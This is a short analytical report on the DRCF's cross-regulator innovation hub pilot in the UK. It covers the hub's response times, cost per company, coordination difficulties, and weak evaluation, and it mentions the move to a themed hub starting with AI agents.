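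DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that the hub received 30 applications, gave nine companies full answers and partly helped another 11. The hub had aimed to reply within 56 days, but the accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days. Including preparation, the pilot cost £1,269,248, or about £63,000 for each of the 20 companies it helped.

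Much of the delay came from coordination between the regulators, which was also what made the service useful. Every regulator involved had to approve each answer through its own internal procedure, and they differed in how much risk they would accept in giving advice. Some were still developing their policy on the subject. Companies' questions also needed refining, since applicants often did not know enough about the rules to ask the right ones. The regulators admitted that their answers were not yet fully cohesive.

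Users of the hub were positive. One company had been about to launch in Britain without knowing the regulatory requirements, and another put more resources into the British market after getting its answer. In *Regulation isn’t a roadblock*, Jones (2025) quotes a user who said the hub "extended my questions into areas I didn't know I needed to ask about". But Jones runs the DRCF, and the outside evaluators relied mainly on documents and interviews. There was no comparison group of similar companies that received no help, so nobody can say how much money the advice saved.

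The hub moved the work of reconciling four sets of rules from companies to regulators, but it did not remove any overlap. The time the regulators took suggests the work is hard even for the people who wrote the rules. A small company would probably have found it harder still. The cost per company could fall if others learn from the eight anonymous case studies the hub published, or if regulators use what they learned to write clearer joint guidance.

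The DRCF replaced the pilot with a hub that deals with one theme at a time, starting with AI agents in October 2025. The choice makes sense because, as Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* explains, an agent that shops or manages money for someone can fall under all four regulators. Answering a question once for a group of companies should also be cheaper than answering it 20 times, though companies with unusual products will still need individual advice.
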